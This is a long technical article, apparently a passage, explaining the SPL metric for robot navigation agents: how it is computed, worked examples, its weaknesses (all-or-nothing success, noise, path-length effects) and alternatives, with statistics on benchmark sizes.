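# Success weighted by Path Length (SPL): how the navigation score works, where it fails, and its alternatives

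## The navigation task and how an episode is scored

Success weighted by Path Length (SPL) is a score for navigation agents, the programs that steer a real or simulated robot to a goal. An evaluator runs the agent through many tests, called episodes. A failed episode scores zero, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length the agent travelled. SPL is the mean score over all episodes. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, on behalf of a working group of eleven researchers from universities and company laboratories. It is still in use. *ERA* (2026), for example, reports SPL on three benchmarks alongside the success rate, the share of episodes that succeed.

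### One PointGoal episode from start to stop

In PointGoal navigation (PointNav), the agent must reach given coordinates in a building it has not seen before. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) describes the task in enough detail to follow a single episode.

The simulated robot is a cylinder 0.2 m wide and 1.5 m high. The simulator places it at a random spot on the floor, facing a random direction, and gives it the goal's coordinates relative to that spot. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020), the page of a yearly competition, gives the example "Go 5m north, 3m west relative to start". The agent gets no map, and none of the test buildings appeared in its training. It has a forward-facing colour camera, an idealized GPS and compass that report its position and heading without error, and, in some versions, a depth camera that measures the distance to each visible surface.

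At every step the agent takes in these readings and picks one of four actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn left 10°, turn right 10°, or stop. The simulator carries out the action and returns the next set of readings. In an empty room, the goal above would be easy to reach. An agent that starts facing north could turn left three times, move forward 23 times and stop. These 27 actions would leave it about 0.13 m from the goal. In a real floor plan, walls and sofas are in the way, and a forward action that hits one moves the agent less than 0.25 m, or not at all.

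The episode ends when the agent issues the stop action or has used 500 actions, well more than an optimal agent would need for any of the goals. It is a success only if the agent issues the stop action within 0.2 m of the goal (the success radius), measured along the shortest walkable route. The working group had suggested 0.4 m for a robot of this width, so the Habitat test is stricter. An agent that runs out of actions fails, even if it is within the success radius.

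Baselines in Savva and colleagues' experiments give an idea of the task's difficulty. A hand-coded agent that turned towards the goal and walked succeeded in 23% of test episodes in Gibson and 12% in Matterport3D, two collections of 3D scans of real buildings. An agent with a depth camera, trained by trial and error over 75 million steps, succeeded in 89% and 69%.

### How ObjectGoal navigation differs

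In ObjectGoal navigation (ObjectNav), the agent receives the name of a category, such as "refrigerator", instead of coordinates, and must find and reach any object of that kind. A PointGoal agent with exact coordinates and a position sensor can always work out the direction of its goal, even if it doesn't know the way. An ObjectGoal agent has to search, and to search well it needs some prior knowledge of what refrigerators look like and where in a house they tend to be.

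In *ObjectNav Revisited*, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) set out rules for this task on behalf of another working group, because researchers had again begun to interpret it inconsistently. The agent must issue the stop action close to an object of the right category, at a place from which a camera could see it. Any instance counts, however far it is from the start. The competition that applied these rules used 30° turns instead of 10° and added two actions to tilt the camera up and down.

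ObjectGoal is now the more active of the two tasks. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2022* (2022) dropped the PointGoal competition and kept the ObjectGoal one. The set-up has changed little since. *RTNav* (Lee, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes the standard benchmark with the same six actions and a limit of 500 steps, and *ERA* uses the same step length, turning angle and step limit. A common test set, HM3D v1, has 2,000 episodes in 20 buildings and only six goal categories. The Matterport3D set has 2,195 episodes in 11 buildings and 21 categories. *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) notes that some of these categories, such as cushions and towels, are small and easily confused.

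### Why the episodes run in a simulator

Habitat is a simulator that loads a scan of a building, moves a virtual robot through it, and renders what a camera would see from any position. AI2-THOR, MINOS and the Gibson simulator are similar. Savva and colleagues give several reasons for training in software. Physical robots are slow and expensive to train, a badly trained one can damage itself or its surroundings, and other laboratories cannot recreate exactly the same conditions. Speed alone is almost reason enough. At one action per second, a single robot would need almost two and a half years to take 75 million steps, whereas Habitat renders several thousand camera frames per second on one processor thread.

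Simulation also makes scoring easier. The simulator has the building's complete geometry and the agent's exact position, so it can check an arrival or compute a shortest path with no extra effort. With a physical robot, someone has to measure these things. Batra and colleagues report that in the real-world part of a 2020 competition, the organizers used separate positioning devices to find the robot's distance from the object and checked the camera images by hand to see whether the object was in view.

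Anderson and colleagues recommended simulation mostly because it makes experiments reproducible. They acknowledged that roboticists distrust it, citing the old joke that simulations are "doomed to succeed". They also wanted simulators to come with software for moving trained agents onto physical robots.

### Why the working group wanted one number

By 2018, two years of rapid work on navigation had produced results that were hard to compare. Some researchers tested their agents in buildings the agents had never seen. Others let the agent explore for a few minutes first, and others trained it for the equivalent of days or weeks in the test building. Some assumed that the agent had perfect knowledge of its own movement. Protocols also differed on whether the agent had to recognize that it had arrived. A success rate of 80% could therefore mean very different things, so Anderson and colleagues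 convened the group to standardize the definitions. They followed the example of computer vision, where very fast progress had followed agreement on common tasks and measures.

They wrote that a measure should capture the most pertinent aspects of performance and remain reasonably simple to interpret. This was difficult for navigation because performance has many aspects, such as how close the agent came to the goal and how long it took. The group discussed ways to combine these factors and settled on a single summary measure for comparing agents, with everything else as auxiliary information. A single measure produces a ranking even when several agents would each come first on a different one. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2019* (2019) used SPL this way, and its leaderboards list no other score.

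Researchers had agreed on the score, but Savva and colleagues found that the PointGoal definition still left open whether the agent receives the goal's coordinates only at the start or again at every step. In some earlier experiments, agents jumped between fixed points 1 to 2 m apart, while in others they moved over a grid with a spacing of 1 cm. A paper that reports an SPL value therefore needs to state the set-up it used.

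### The agent must declare that it has arrived

The working group's first recommendation is that the agent have a special action for ending the episode, which the group called DONE and Habitat calls stop, and that the evaluator judge the agent's position when it takes that action. Under some earlier protocols, the episode ended in success as soon as the agent came near enough to the goal, so an agent that wandered past by accident would get full credit. The group considered it essential that an agent recognize the goal and not "merely stumble upon" it.

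How hard it is to decide when to stop depends on the agent's sensors. An agent with the goal's exact coordinates and an exact GPS can decide by subtracting its position from the goal's. Savva and colleagues gave this stopping rule to an agent that otherwise moved at random, and it succeeded in 3% of the Gibson test episodes. The decision is much harder when the agent must recognize a chair or estimate its own position from camera images. Agents had to estimate their position this way in the 2020 PointGoal competition because the organizers had removed the GPS and compass.

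*IntentReact* (2026) does not follow the recommendation. It uses an oracle stopping condition, under which the agent succeeds if it gets within 1 m of the goal in at most 300 steps and does not have to decide when to stop. That may be reasonable for a study of steering, but its success rates and SPL values are not comparable with those of agents that must decide when to stop.

### Distance means walking distance

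The second recommendation is to measure proximity by geodesic distance, the length of the shortest route around obstacles. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance can be badly misleading, as in the group's example of a goal behind a wall. Suppose the agent and the goal are on opposite sides of a thin wall, each half a metre from it, and the nearest door is 4 m along the wall. The straight-line distance is 1 m, but the route through the door is about 8 m. An evaluator using straight-line distance might count this agent as having arrived when it still had those 8 m to travel.

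The ratio of the two distances also gives a rough measure of how hard an episode is. A ratio near 1 means the agent can walk almost straight to the goal. When Savva and colleagues generated their Gibson episodes, 37% initially had a ratio of 1.1 or less. They discarded enough of these to reduce their share to 10%, and found that every metric looked inflated without this filtering.

Habitat computes geodesic distances using a navigation mesh, a map of the floor area on which an agent of a given size can stand. According to AI Habitat's *esp::nav::PathFinder class*, the documentation of the simulator's path planner, the software builds the mesh by treating the agent as a rigid upright cylinder and dividing the scanned building into small cubes. The mesh includes every surface where the cylinder could rest on top of a solid cube without cutting into anything or hanging over an edge, subject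 to limits on slope and step height. The software then covers these surfaces with flat convex polygons and links neighbouring polygons in a graph. Any straight line within a convex polygon is free of obstacles, so the planner only has to find the best chain of polygons from start to goal. The geodesic distance is the length of the resulting route.

The mesh depends on the size of the robot. When the organizers of the 2020 competition switched to a wider robot, many of the previous year's episodes became impossible because it could not fit through the gaps. A mesh can also split into disconnected regions. Habitat reports an infinite distance between points in different regions, and *OpenFrontier* (2026) excludes such episodes from its count. The evaluator computes the shortest distance, and the agent has no access to it, as *ReMemNav* (2026) specifies for its own tests.

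### What an evaluator could record, and what SPL uses

The simulator can compute many measurements from an episode. AI Habitat's documentation page *habitat.tasks.nav.nav module* lists success, distance to the goal, collisions and SPL as separate measures. Anderson and colleagues encouraged researchers to report additional figures, including the final distance to the goal, the number of contacts with obstacles, and the time and energy spent moving. Batra and colleagues mention the number of actions as another possible measure, and *IntentReact* reports the average number of steps in its successful episodes.

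Two imaginary agents show how little of this affects the score. Both start facing north with their backs against a wall, and the goal is 5 m north and 3 m west. The direct agent takes the 27 actions described earlier. The clumsy agent turns around to face the wall (18 turns), pushes against it four times without moving, turns back around (18 more), and then takes the same 27 actions.

| Quantity | Direct agent | Clumsy agent | Part of SPL? |
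|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | yes | yes | yes |
| Path length | 5.75 m | 5.75 m | yes |
| Final distance to goal | 0.13 m | 0.13 m | only as the yes-or-no test of arrival |
| Number of actions | 27 | 67 | no |
| Time, at one second per action | 27 s | 67 s | no |
| Collisions | 0 | 4 | no |
| Energy | less | more | no |

The two agents receive the same SPL. The formula also uses the length of the shortest path, but that depends only on the building, the start and the goal, which are the same for both agents. An agent's behavior affects its score only through whether it arrives and how far it travels.

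## How SPL is calculated and what it rewards

Anderson and colleagues define SPL over a test of $N$ episodes as

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{S_1 r_1 + S_2 r_2 + \dots + S_N r_N}{N}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\ell_i}{\max(\ell_i,\,p_i)}$$

For each episode $i$, $S_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. The path ratio $r_i$ is 1 when the agent took a shortest path and 0.5 when it travelled twice as far as necessary. Its denominator is the larger of the two lengths, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.

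In ObjectGoal navigation, an agent told to find a chair can stop at any chair, and Batra and colleagues take $\ell_i$ to be the distance from the start to the nearest one. An agent that misses that chair and stops at one on the far side of the house succeeds, but with a low score.

The notation varies between papers. In *NavTrust* (2026), $L_i$ is the length of the path travelled, while in *ADAPT* (2026) it is the length of the shortest path. Some papers also report SPL as a percentage, so 0.43 and 43 can be the same score.

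### Five episodes by hand

| Episode | What the agent does | $S$ | Shortest length | Travelled length | Path ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes a shortest path and stops at the goal | 1 | 5 m | 5 m | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Makes a small detour, then arrives | 1 | 8 m | 10 m | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Tries the wrong room first, then arrives | 1 | 6 m | 12 m | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Wanders until it runs out of actions | 0 | 9 m | 30 m | 0.30 | 0 |
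| 5 | Issues the stop action immediately | 0 | 4 m | 0 m | 1.00 | 0 |

The scores add up to 2.30, and dividing by five gives an SPL of 0.46. The path ratio is meaningful only when the agent reaches the goal. In episode 5, the ratio is 1 even though the agent never moved, because the larger of the two lengths is then the shortest-path length.

In the working group's examples, an agent that succeeds in half of its episodes, always on a shortest path, has an SPL of 0.5. So does an agent that succeeds every time but travels twice the shortest length. An agent that succeeds half the time and travels twice the shortest length has an SPL of 0.25.

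The group called SPL a "rather stringent measure" and expected 0.5 to be a good score in reasonably complex buildings that are new to the agent. It added that the SPL of human subjects would give a more reliable yardstick for each dataset. *F2A-ObjectNav* (Mirghasemi and Taheri, 2026) includes a small comparison of this kind. A person controlling the simulated robot found the object every time, with an SPL of 0.86 in a single room and 0.67 in three connected rooms. The best automatic configuration scored 0.76 and 0.54. The human operator lost a third of the available score in the three-room layout, presumably because people also have to look for things.

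Imprecise movement can also lower the highest SPL an agent can reach. The PointGoal competitions of 2020 and 2021 simulated a robot with noisy movements, and *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent with perfect position sensors could reach an SPL of at most 0.76 under those conditions.

### Success rate times path ratio

Failed episodes add nothing to the sum, so only the path ratios of the successful ones matter. Call the number of successful episodes $K$. Then

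$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,S_i=1} r_i = \frac{K}{N}\times\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i:\,S_i=1} r_i\right)$$

$K/N$ is the success rate, and the expression in brackets is the mean path ratio of the successful episodes. In the worked example, these are 0.6 and 0.767, and their product is 0.46. Because the mean path ratio is at most 1, SPL can never exceed the success rate. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the mean path ratio, except when an agent never succeeds, in which case SPL is zero and the mean path ratio is undefined.

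This division helps interpret old results. In the PointGoal competition, the winner's SPL rose from 0.21 in 2020 to 0.74 in 2021, which Deitke and colleagues call a major breakthrough. The success rates were 0.28 and 0.96, so the mean path ratio was 0.75 for the 2020 winner and 0.77 for the 2021 winner. Almost all of the gain came from reaching the goal more often, since the successful routes were only slightly more direct.

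However, the mean path ratio covers a different set of episodes for each agent, so an agent that finds only nearby objects can have an excellent ratio. Mirghasemi and Taheri tested their adaptive agent on 25 episodes in each of several simulated environments. It succeeded in 21 episodes in AI2-THOR, with a mean path ratio of 0.62, but in only 11 in ProcTHOR, with a ratio of 0.84. The higher ratio may mean that the agent navigated better in ProcTHOR, or that it found only the easy objects there. The difference could also be due to chance, because there were so few episodes and the all-or-nothing success factor makes the score noisy.

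### What a failure costs and what a detour costs

SPL is the product of the success rate and the mean path ratio, so the same percentage gain in either raises the score equally. An agent with a success rate of 0.60 and a mean path ratio of 0.50 has an SPL of 0.30. It can reach 0.33 by raising the success rate to 0.66 or the ratio to 0.55. In the working group's examples, an agent that always succeeds but travels twice the shortest length has an SPL of 0.50, the same as an agent that succeeds half the time and takes the shortest path whenever it does. The group used these examples to illustrate the formula and did not argue that the two agents are equally good.

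Some users would agree that the two are equally good. Suppose a factory manager uses robots to carry parts one way between stations and cares only about deliveries per kilometre driven. Over 100 trips where the shortest route is 10 m, a robot that always arrives but takes a route twice as long as necessary makes 100 deliveries in 2 km. A robot that arrives half the time, by the shortest route, makes 50 deliveries in 1 km if its failed trips are also 10 m long. Both make 50 deliveries per kilometre. If the failed trips are longer, which seems likely for a lost robot, the reliable robot makes more deliveries per kilometre.

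Someone who cannot get out of bed and sends a robot to fetch medicine would mind a short delay much less than the medicine failing to arrive half the time. If the robot moves at half a metre per second, travelling 20 m instead of 10 m adds only 20 seconds.

In many published results, agents with similar SPLs have different success rates. *Beyond Episodic Recall* (2026) compares agents on the 2,000 ObjectGoal episodes of HM3D. ASCENT has a success rate of 65.4% and an SPL of 33.5%, while SR-Nav has a success rate of 58.3% and an SPL of 33.0%. Their SPLs are nearly equal, although ASCENT found the object in about 140 more episodes.

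SPL and success rate can also rank agents in opposite orders. In the 2022 Habitat ObjectGoal competition, an agent pre-trained on computer-generated houses had the highest SPL, 0.32, with a success rate of 54%. An agent that had learned from human demonstrations had the highest success rate, 60%, with an SPL of 0.30. On Matterport3D, *SkillNav* (2026) reports 48.3% success and an SPL of 25.5% for its own agent, against 50.8% and 19.5% for the earlier MerNav. The mean path ratios are 0.53 and 0.38, so SkillNav's routes were much more direct. Whether more direct routes justify a success rate 2.5 points lower depends on the application.

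Each extra metre of detour lowers the score by less than the one before. When the shortest path is 10 m, the first 10 m of detour lowers a successful episode's score by 0.5, the next 10 m by 0.17, and the 10 m after that by 0.08. A success after travelling ten times the shortest path length still scores 0.1, while giving up scores 0. An agent designed purely for SPL should therefore keep looking until it runs out of actions. A user whose robot is low on battery may prefer that it give up and come back.

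### Short and long episodes

SPL averages the scores of episodes, so each episode counts equally whatever its length. Suppose a test has one episode of 1 m and one of 30 m, and an agent succeeds in both but travels 1 m further than necessary, for a total of 32 m. If the extra metre is in the short episode, the agent scores 0.5 and 1, and its SPL is 0.75. If the extra metre is in the long episode, the agent scores 1 and 0.97, and its SPL is 0.98.

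A path ratio of 0.9 allows a detour of one ninth of the shortest length, which is 0.11 m on a 1 m path and 3.3 m on a 30 m path. A single extra step of 0.25 m lowers the ratio to 0.8 on the 1 m path. On the 30 m path, the agent could take 13 extra steps and still be above 0.9.

For this reason, Batra and colleagues warn against using SPL to compare results across datasets, or across parts of one dataset, whose shortest paths differ significantly in length. In the two test sets they describe, these paths range from 1 to 30 m for Habitat's ObjectGoal episodes and from 0.71 to 16.8 m for RoboTHOR, a set of artist-built apartments. An agent that always reaches its goal but travels 1 m farther than the shortest path would score 0.67 on paths of 2 m, 0.91 on paths of 10 m and 0.97 on paths of 30 m, without navigating any better.

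Real agents do not waste a fixed distance, though, because a longer route gives them more opportunities to take a wrong turn. *SkillNav* describes long distances as the setting where efficient paths are hardest to maintain. Its agent's SPL is 25.5% on Matterport3D, which has the longest distances of its three benchmarks, and 43.2% on version 0.2 of HM3D. A longer route reduces the SPL penalty for a small mistake but makes large mistakes more likely, and the net effect will depend on the agent and the buildings. Matterport3D also has more object categories, so the 18-point difference alone does not show how much each factor contributes.

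Even results on nominally the same dataset may not be comparable. *SkillNav* removed problematic episodes from version 0.1 of HM3D before computing its scores. *GLAM* (2026) uses half of the HM3D episodes, so it does not compare its figures with those from the full set. *SuperNav* (2026) lists SPL values at different success radii, and a larger radius makes success easier.

### The case for SPL

SPL has lasted despite these oddities partly because it is easy to compute and explain, with only three inputs per episode. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) applied the formula unchanged to 180 tasks in the video game Minecraft. It roughly estimated the length of the player's path by sampling the player's position about once a second, and the length of the shortest route by using a standard search algorithm.

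SPL is also bounded. Each episode contributes between 0 and $1/N$, so a single disastrous episode cannot dominate the average. In contrast, one long episode can distort the mean path length. If an agent travels 10 m in each of nine episodes and 100 m in the tenth, its mean is 19 m, almost double its usual distance. Comparing each path with the shortest one also puts a 3 m task and a 20 m task on the same scale, though imperfectly.

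SPL does not depend on the robot's set of actions, because it measures the path in metres whether the robot turns in steps of 10° or 30° or steers continuously. Counting actions instead would favour the robot with the largest step. Batra and colleagues see SPL's independence from the action set as an advantage because it allows comparisons across different robots, though they note that turning on the spot does not lower the score. The comparison is cleanest when the robots are the same size, since a wide robot may have a longer shortest path than a narrow one.

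SPL trades success against path efficiency at an arbitrary rate, which is a serious objection to ranking agents by SPL alone. The objection is much weaker when a paper also reports the success rate, as nearly all do, because readers can then separate the two factors and weigh them as they see fit.

### The figures its authors wanted beside it

Anderson and colleagues never meant SPL to stand alone, and their full list of auxiliary measures has six entries:

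- the success rate as a function of the path ratio, which would show, for example, how many episodes succeeded within twice the shortest length;
- the distance to the goal at the end of the episode, in metres or as a fraction of the shortest length;
- SPL at a range of success radii;
- the distribution of path ratios;
- the number of infractions, such as contacts with obstacles;
- the time and energy the robot spent moving.

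The distribution of path ratios would show differences between agents that the mean does not. A mean of 0.6 could come from an agent that always makes a moderate detour, or from one that goes straight to the goal half the time and gets badly lost the other half. A plot of success against path ratio goes further by letting readers set their own limit on an acceptable detour, without relying on how the formula weighs success against path length.

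### SPL in competitions and current research

Yearly competitions established SPL as a standard measure. The 2019 PointGoal winner scored 0.948 with a depth camera and 0.805 with only a colour camera. In 2020, the organizers removed the GPS and compass and added noise to the sensors and movements, which lowered the winning score to 0.21. After the 2021 winner came within 0.02 of the ceiling, the organizers considered the task solved. The 2021 and 2022 SoundSpaces competitions, in which the agent must find the source of a sound, also ranked entries by SPL.

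A ready-made implementation also helped SPL spread. AI Habitat's documentation describes it on the page *habitat.tasks.nav.nav.SPL class*, which refers to the 2018 report. The survey *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation* (Ieong and Tang, 2025) tabulates PointGoal methods published from 2019 to 2024 and lists success rate and SPL for almost all of them. Newer PointGoal work such as *NavOL* (2026) still reports both. *MOON* (2025), a study of route planning for object search, uses SPL as its primary measure.

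Benchmarks from 2026 generally report SPL alongside other metrics. *NavVerse* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated four-legged robot on routes that may lead out of a building into the street. It reports success rate, SPL, collisions, clearance from obstacles, the share of the route on suitable ground, and how much new area the robot covers per metre. *NavArena* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports SPL with collision rate and average number of steps. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) uses SPL to measure efficiency, and its many other metrics include completed sub-instructions and the ability to follow a person. *NavTrust* computes success rate and SPL with clean and with corrupted inputs, then reports what fraction of each clean score remains when the inputs are corrupted.

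SPL is equally common in vision-and-language navigation, where the agent follows written directions such as "go towards the kitchen". Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, call it a key metric because it covers both success and efficiency. They also list the final distance to the goal and measures of how closely the agent's path follows a reference path.

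Researchers have also adapted the formula to other tasks. For a series of goals, Progress weighted by Path Length replaces the success factor with the fraction of goals reached. *Beyond Episodic Recall* also uses a stricter version, which gives no credit unless the agent reaches every goal in order. Another variant requires the agent to identify the right object as well as reach it. *ADAPT* keeps SPL and adds a score based on the number of actions.

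The table below lists selected scores published between June and September 2026. Two further sources are *LocalNav* (2026), which tests ObjectGoal agents on HM3D-OVON, a benchmark with a much wider range of object names, and the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026), whose row comes from a benchmark with written directions. The mean path ratio is SPL divided by the success rate.

| Test set | Agent | Success rate | SPL | Mean path ratio | Source |
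|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D, half of the episodes | BSC-Nav | 78.5% | 47.7% | 0.61 | *GLAM*, September |
| HM3D v0.2 | SkillNav | 75.9% | 43.2% | 0.57 | *SkillNav*, July |
| Matterport3D | SkillNav | 48.3% | 25.5% | 0.53 | *SkillNav*, July |
| HM3D-OVON | LocalNav with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.6% | 22.8% | 0.55 | *LocalNav*, June |
| NavVerse, ObjectGoal | UniNaVid | 11.6% | 2.6% | 0.22 | Wu and colleagues, July |
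| Written directions | Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 65.5% | 61.2% | 0.93 | *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*, June |

The rows come from different test sets, so they do not form a ranking. Four of the five ObjectGoal results have mean path ratios between 0.53 and 0.61, even though their success rates range from 42% to 79%. The agent with written directions has a ratio of 0.93. The likely reason is that directions tell the agent which way to go, whereas an ObjectGoal agent must search, and the formula compares its path with that of someone who already knew where the object was. A ratio of 0.55 in ObjectGoal is therefore not evidence of poor steering. The need to search also helps explain why an ObjectGoal agent with a 79% success rate still has an SPL just below the 0.5 that the working group expected to be good.

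## The all-or-nothing success test

The success factor in SPL is either 0 or 1. Batra and colleagues give the example of an agent that travels 30 m towards its goal and stops just outside the success radius. It scores 0, the same as an agent that never leaves its starting position.

Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Answering Without Arriving*, tested agents that must find an object in a simulated house and then answer questions about a route through it. Over 200 episodes, four very different agents all had an SPL of 0.000. One stopped immediately and one acted at random. The other two used vision-language models, which take in images and text, and travelled 1.03 m and 0.46 m on average.

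Because SPL cannot distinguish such agents, Garg and colleagues also record the path length and the distance reduction, which is the initial distance to the goal minus the final distance. Here the path lengths suggest that the zeros were fair. If the target was in another room, the agent started at least 4.5 m away and had to get within 1.5 m, so it had to travel at least 3 m. But a zero score doesn't show why an agent failed. The agent that averaged 1.03 m got stuck in 172 of its 200 episodes, meaning it took eight actions in a row without changing position. Turning to look around counted towards the eight, so some of these episodes may have ended while the agent was still searching.

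Other agents that scored zero came very close to succeeding. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues, 2022) reports nine episodes of a PointGoal agent running on a real robot. On average, the robot covered 92% of the distance to the goal, but it succeeded only once. The success radius was 0.36 m, so a robot that starts 5 m from the goal and covers 92% of the distance stops 0.40 m away and fails. *AgenticJevNav* (2026) reports a trial that ended 0.024 m beyond its limit of 1.6 m.

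Most failures are probably not near misses, though. In *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026), the agent stopped more than 5 m from the goal in 69.3% of its failures. The agent stops when its estimated probability of having arrived passes a threshold. Its success rate stayed between 51.6% and 53.3% for every threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, and choosing the best threshold for each episode in hindsight raised the rate only to 61.5%.

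*Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) examines 18 failures of an agent that followed written directions. In five, the agent took essentially the right route but stopped in the wrong place. One of these stops was 3.03 m from the goal, just outside the 3 m success radius. In another failure, the agent followed a red carpet through six rooms and stopped 34 m away. SPL gives both episodes 0, whereas SoftSPL, a variant that gives credit for partial progress, would score them differently.

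### How many episodes a comparison needs

All-or-nothing scoring also makes SPL noisy. Batra and colleagues imagine an agent that takes nearly the same path in every episode but, because its movements are imprecise, ends sometimes just inside the success radius and sometimes just outside. Its score then jumps between 0 and the path ratio.

Suppose the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and its path ratio is always $e$. Its score in one episode is $X = Se$, where $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Since $S^2 = S$, the mean of $X$ is $pe$ and the mean of $X^2$ is $pe^2$. The variance is therefore

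$$\text{Var}(X) = pe^2 - (pe)^2 = p(1-p)e^2$$

SPL is the mean of $N$ such scores. If the episodes are independent, its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\text{SPL}) = \frac{p(1-p)e^2}{N}$$

Batra and colleagues print a slightly different expression, which has the square of the mean SPL in place of $e^2$ and does not divide by $N$. Since the mean SPL is about $pe$, their version is roughly $p(1-p)p^2e^2$. For $p = 0.5$ and $e = 0.9$, that is 0.051, while the correct variance is 0.2025 for one episode and 0.002 for the mean of 100 episodes. Their conclusion that SPL is noisy still holds.

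The standard error, the square root of the variance of the mean, measures how far an SPL value typically lies from the value that an endless test would give. With the same $p$ and $e$, it is 0.045 for 100 episodes and about 0.014 for 994. The table compares two agents whose results are independent. The third column gives the smallest difference in measured SPL that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The last column gives the true difference that a test of that size would detect four times out of five.

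| Episodes | Standard error of one SPL | Significant difference | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.090 | 0.249 | 0.357 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.125 | 0.178 |
| 994 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.057 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.040 |

Therefore, 100 episodes are enough to distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one, but not to rank two good agents whose SPLs differ by 0.03. The noise is greatest when $p$ is 0.5. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time with the same path ratio, the standard error at 100 episodes falls to 0.027.

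Tests of this size have become common because querying a large commercial model at every step is slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues use 100 episodes per benchmark. On R2R-CE, one of their two benchmarks with written directions, they ran each of the fourteen models in their main comparison three times on the same episodes. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points across its three runs. Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, had mean success rates of 83.0% and 82.3%, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 3.5 points, so these results don't show which is better.

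A perfect result can overstate an agent's true success rate. In *Ask to Evolve* (2026), an agent succeeded in all 100 episodes of several benchmarks. An agent with a true success rate of 97% would get a perfect result on any one of those benchmarks about one time in twenty.

Researchers can detect smaller differences between two agents in a small test by comparing them episode by episode. Both agents usually face the same starts and goals, so they tend to succeed and fail in the same episodes, and these shared results cancel out when the scores are subtracted. Suppose two agents have the same outcome in 80% of episodes, and each succeeds alone in 10%. With a path ratio of 0.9 for both, the smallest significant difference in SPL at 100 episodes drops from 0.125 to 0.079. This calculation requires the result of every episode, but most papers report only the averages.

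The table may also be too optimistic. Episodes in the same building share the same narrow doors and badly scanned furniture, so their outcomes aren't fully independent. A test with 2,000 episodes in 20 buildings therefore provides less information about how an agent would perform in new buildings than a test with 2,000 episodes in 2,000 buildings.

### Comparing agents on the episodes they all solved

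When agents differ in how often they succeed, that difference usually dominates their SPLs. If two agents have success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ and mean path ratios $e_A$ and $e_B$, the gap between their SPLs splits exactly into two parts:

$$p_Ae_A - p_Be_B = \frac{e_A+e_B}{2}\,(p_A-p_B) + \frac{p_A+p_B}{2}\,(e_A-e_B)$$

The term with $p_A-p_B$ comes from success, and the term with $e_A-e_B$ comes from the directness of the routes. Partsey and colleagues kept the network that chooses the agent's movements fixed and improved only the one that estimates its position from camera images. The success rate rose from 64.0% to 96.0% and SPL from 51.9% to 76.6%, while the mean path ratio went from 0.81 to 0.80. By the formula, success added 25.7 points to SPL and path length subtracted 1.0. The average final distance to the goal fell from 0.58 m to 0.20 m, so stopping 38 cm closer on average raised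 SPL by about 25 points.

Variation in success also causes most of the noise in SPL. If the success rate is $p$ and the path ratio in successful episodes has mean $e$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of one episode's score is $p(1-p)e^2 + p\sigma^2$. With $p = 0.5$, $e = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the success term is 0.2025 and the path term is 0.005. This makes it hard to tell from SPL whether a new planner produces shorter routes.

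Dividing SPL by the success rate doesn't fix this, because each agent's ratio covers only the episodes it solved. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that Zhou and colleagues tested on the 100 R2R-CE episodes, had an excellent mean path ratio of 0.92, but it solved only five episodes. When a separate program suggested places to go next, the model solved 43 and its ratio fell to 0.79, probably because the additional episodes were harder.

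A fairer method is to average the path ratios over only the episodes that every agent solved. Success is 1 for every agent in those episodes, so SPL equals the mean path ratio. The following example has two easy episodes and two hard ones.

| Episode | Path ratio of agent A | Path ratio of agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Hard 1 | 0.5 | failed |
| Hard 2 | 0.5 | failed |
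| SPL | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Mean over the agent's own successes | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Mean over the episodes both solved | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Agent B seems to take more direct routes when we compare all the episodes each agent solved, but agent A was more direct in the two episodes they both solved. The paper that introduced Success weighted by Completion Time makes this kind of comparison.

*Ask to Evolve* reports a comparison that meets this condition without discarding anything. Its agent followed written directions in 100 episodes and could ask for help from a second model with access to the map. It succeeded every time, with an SPL of 82.2%. It then repeated the episodes without asking for help, using notes and images it had kept from the first visit. Its SPL rose to 93.3%, and because it again succeeded every time, the 11-point gain must come entirely from shorter routes.

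Usually, however, the method discards the hard episodes, which are often the ones where good route-finding matters most. In the example above, agent A's long detours disappear from the comparison. The set of shared episodes can also become very small. Two agents that each succeed half the time, independently, share only about 25 of 100 episodes, and adding Qwen3.5-4B to a comparison would leave at most five. Adding a third, weaker agent can therefore change the result for any pair. Comparing agents two at a time avoids this, but each pair then has its own set of episodes, so the results don't produce a single ranking.

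### How the score depends on the radius

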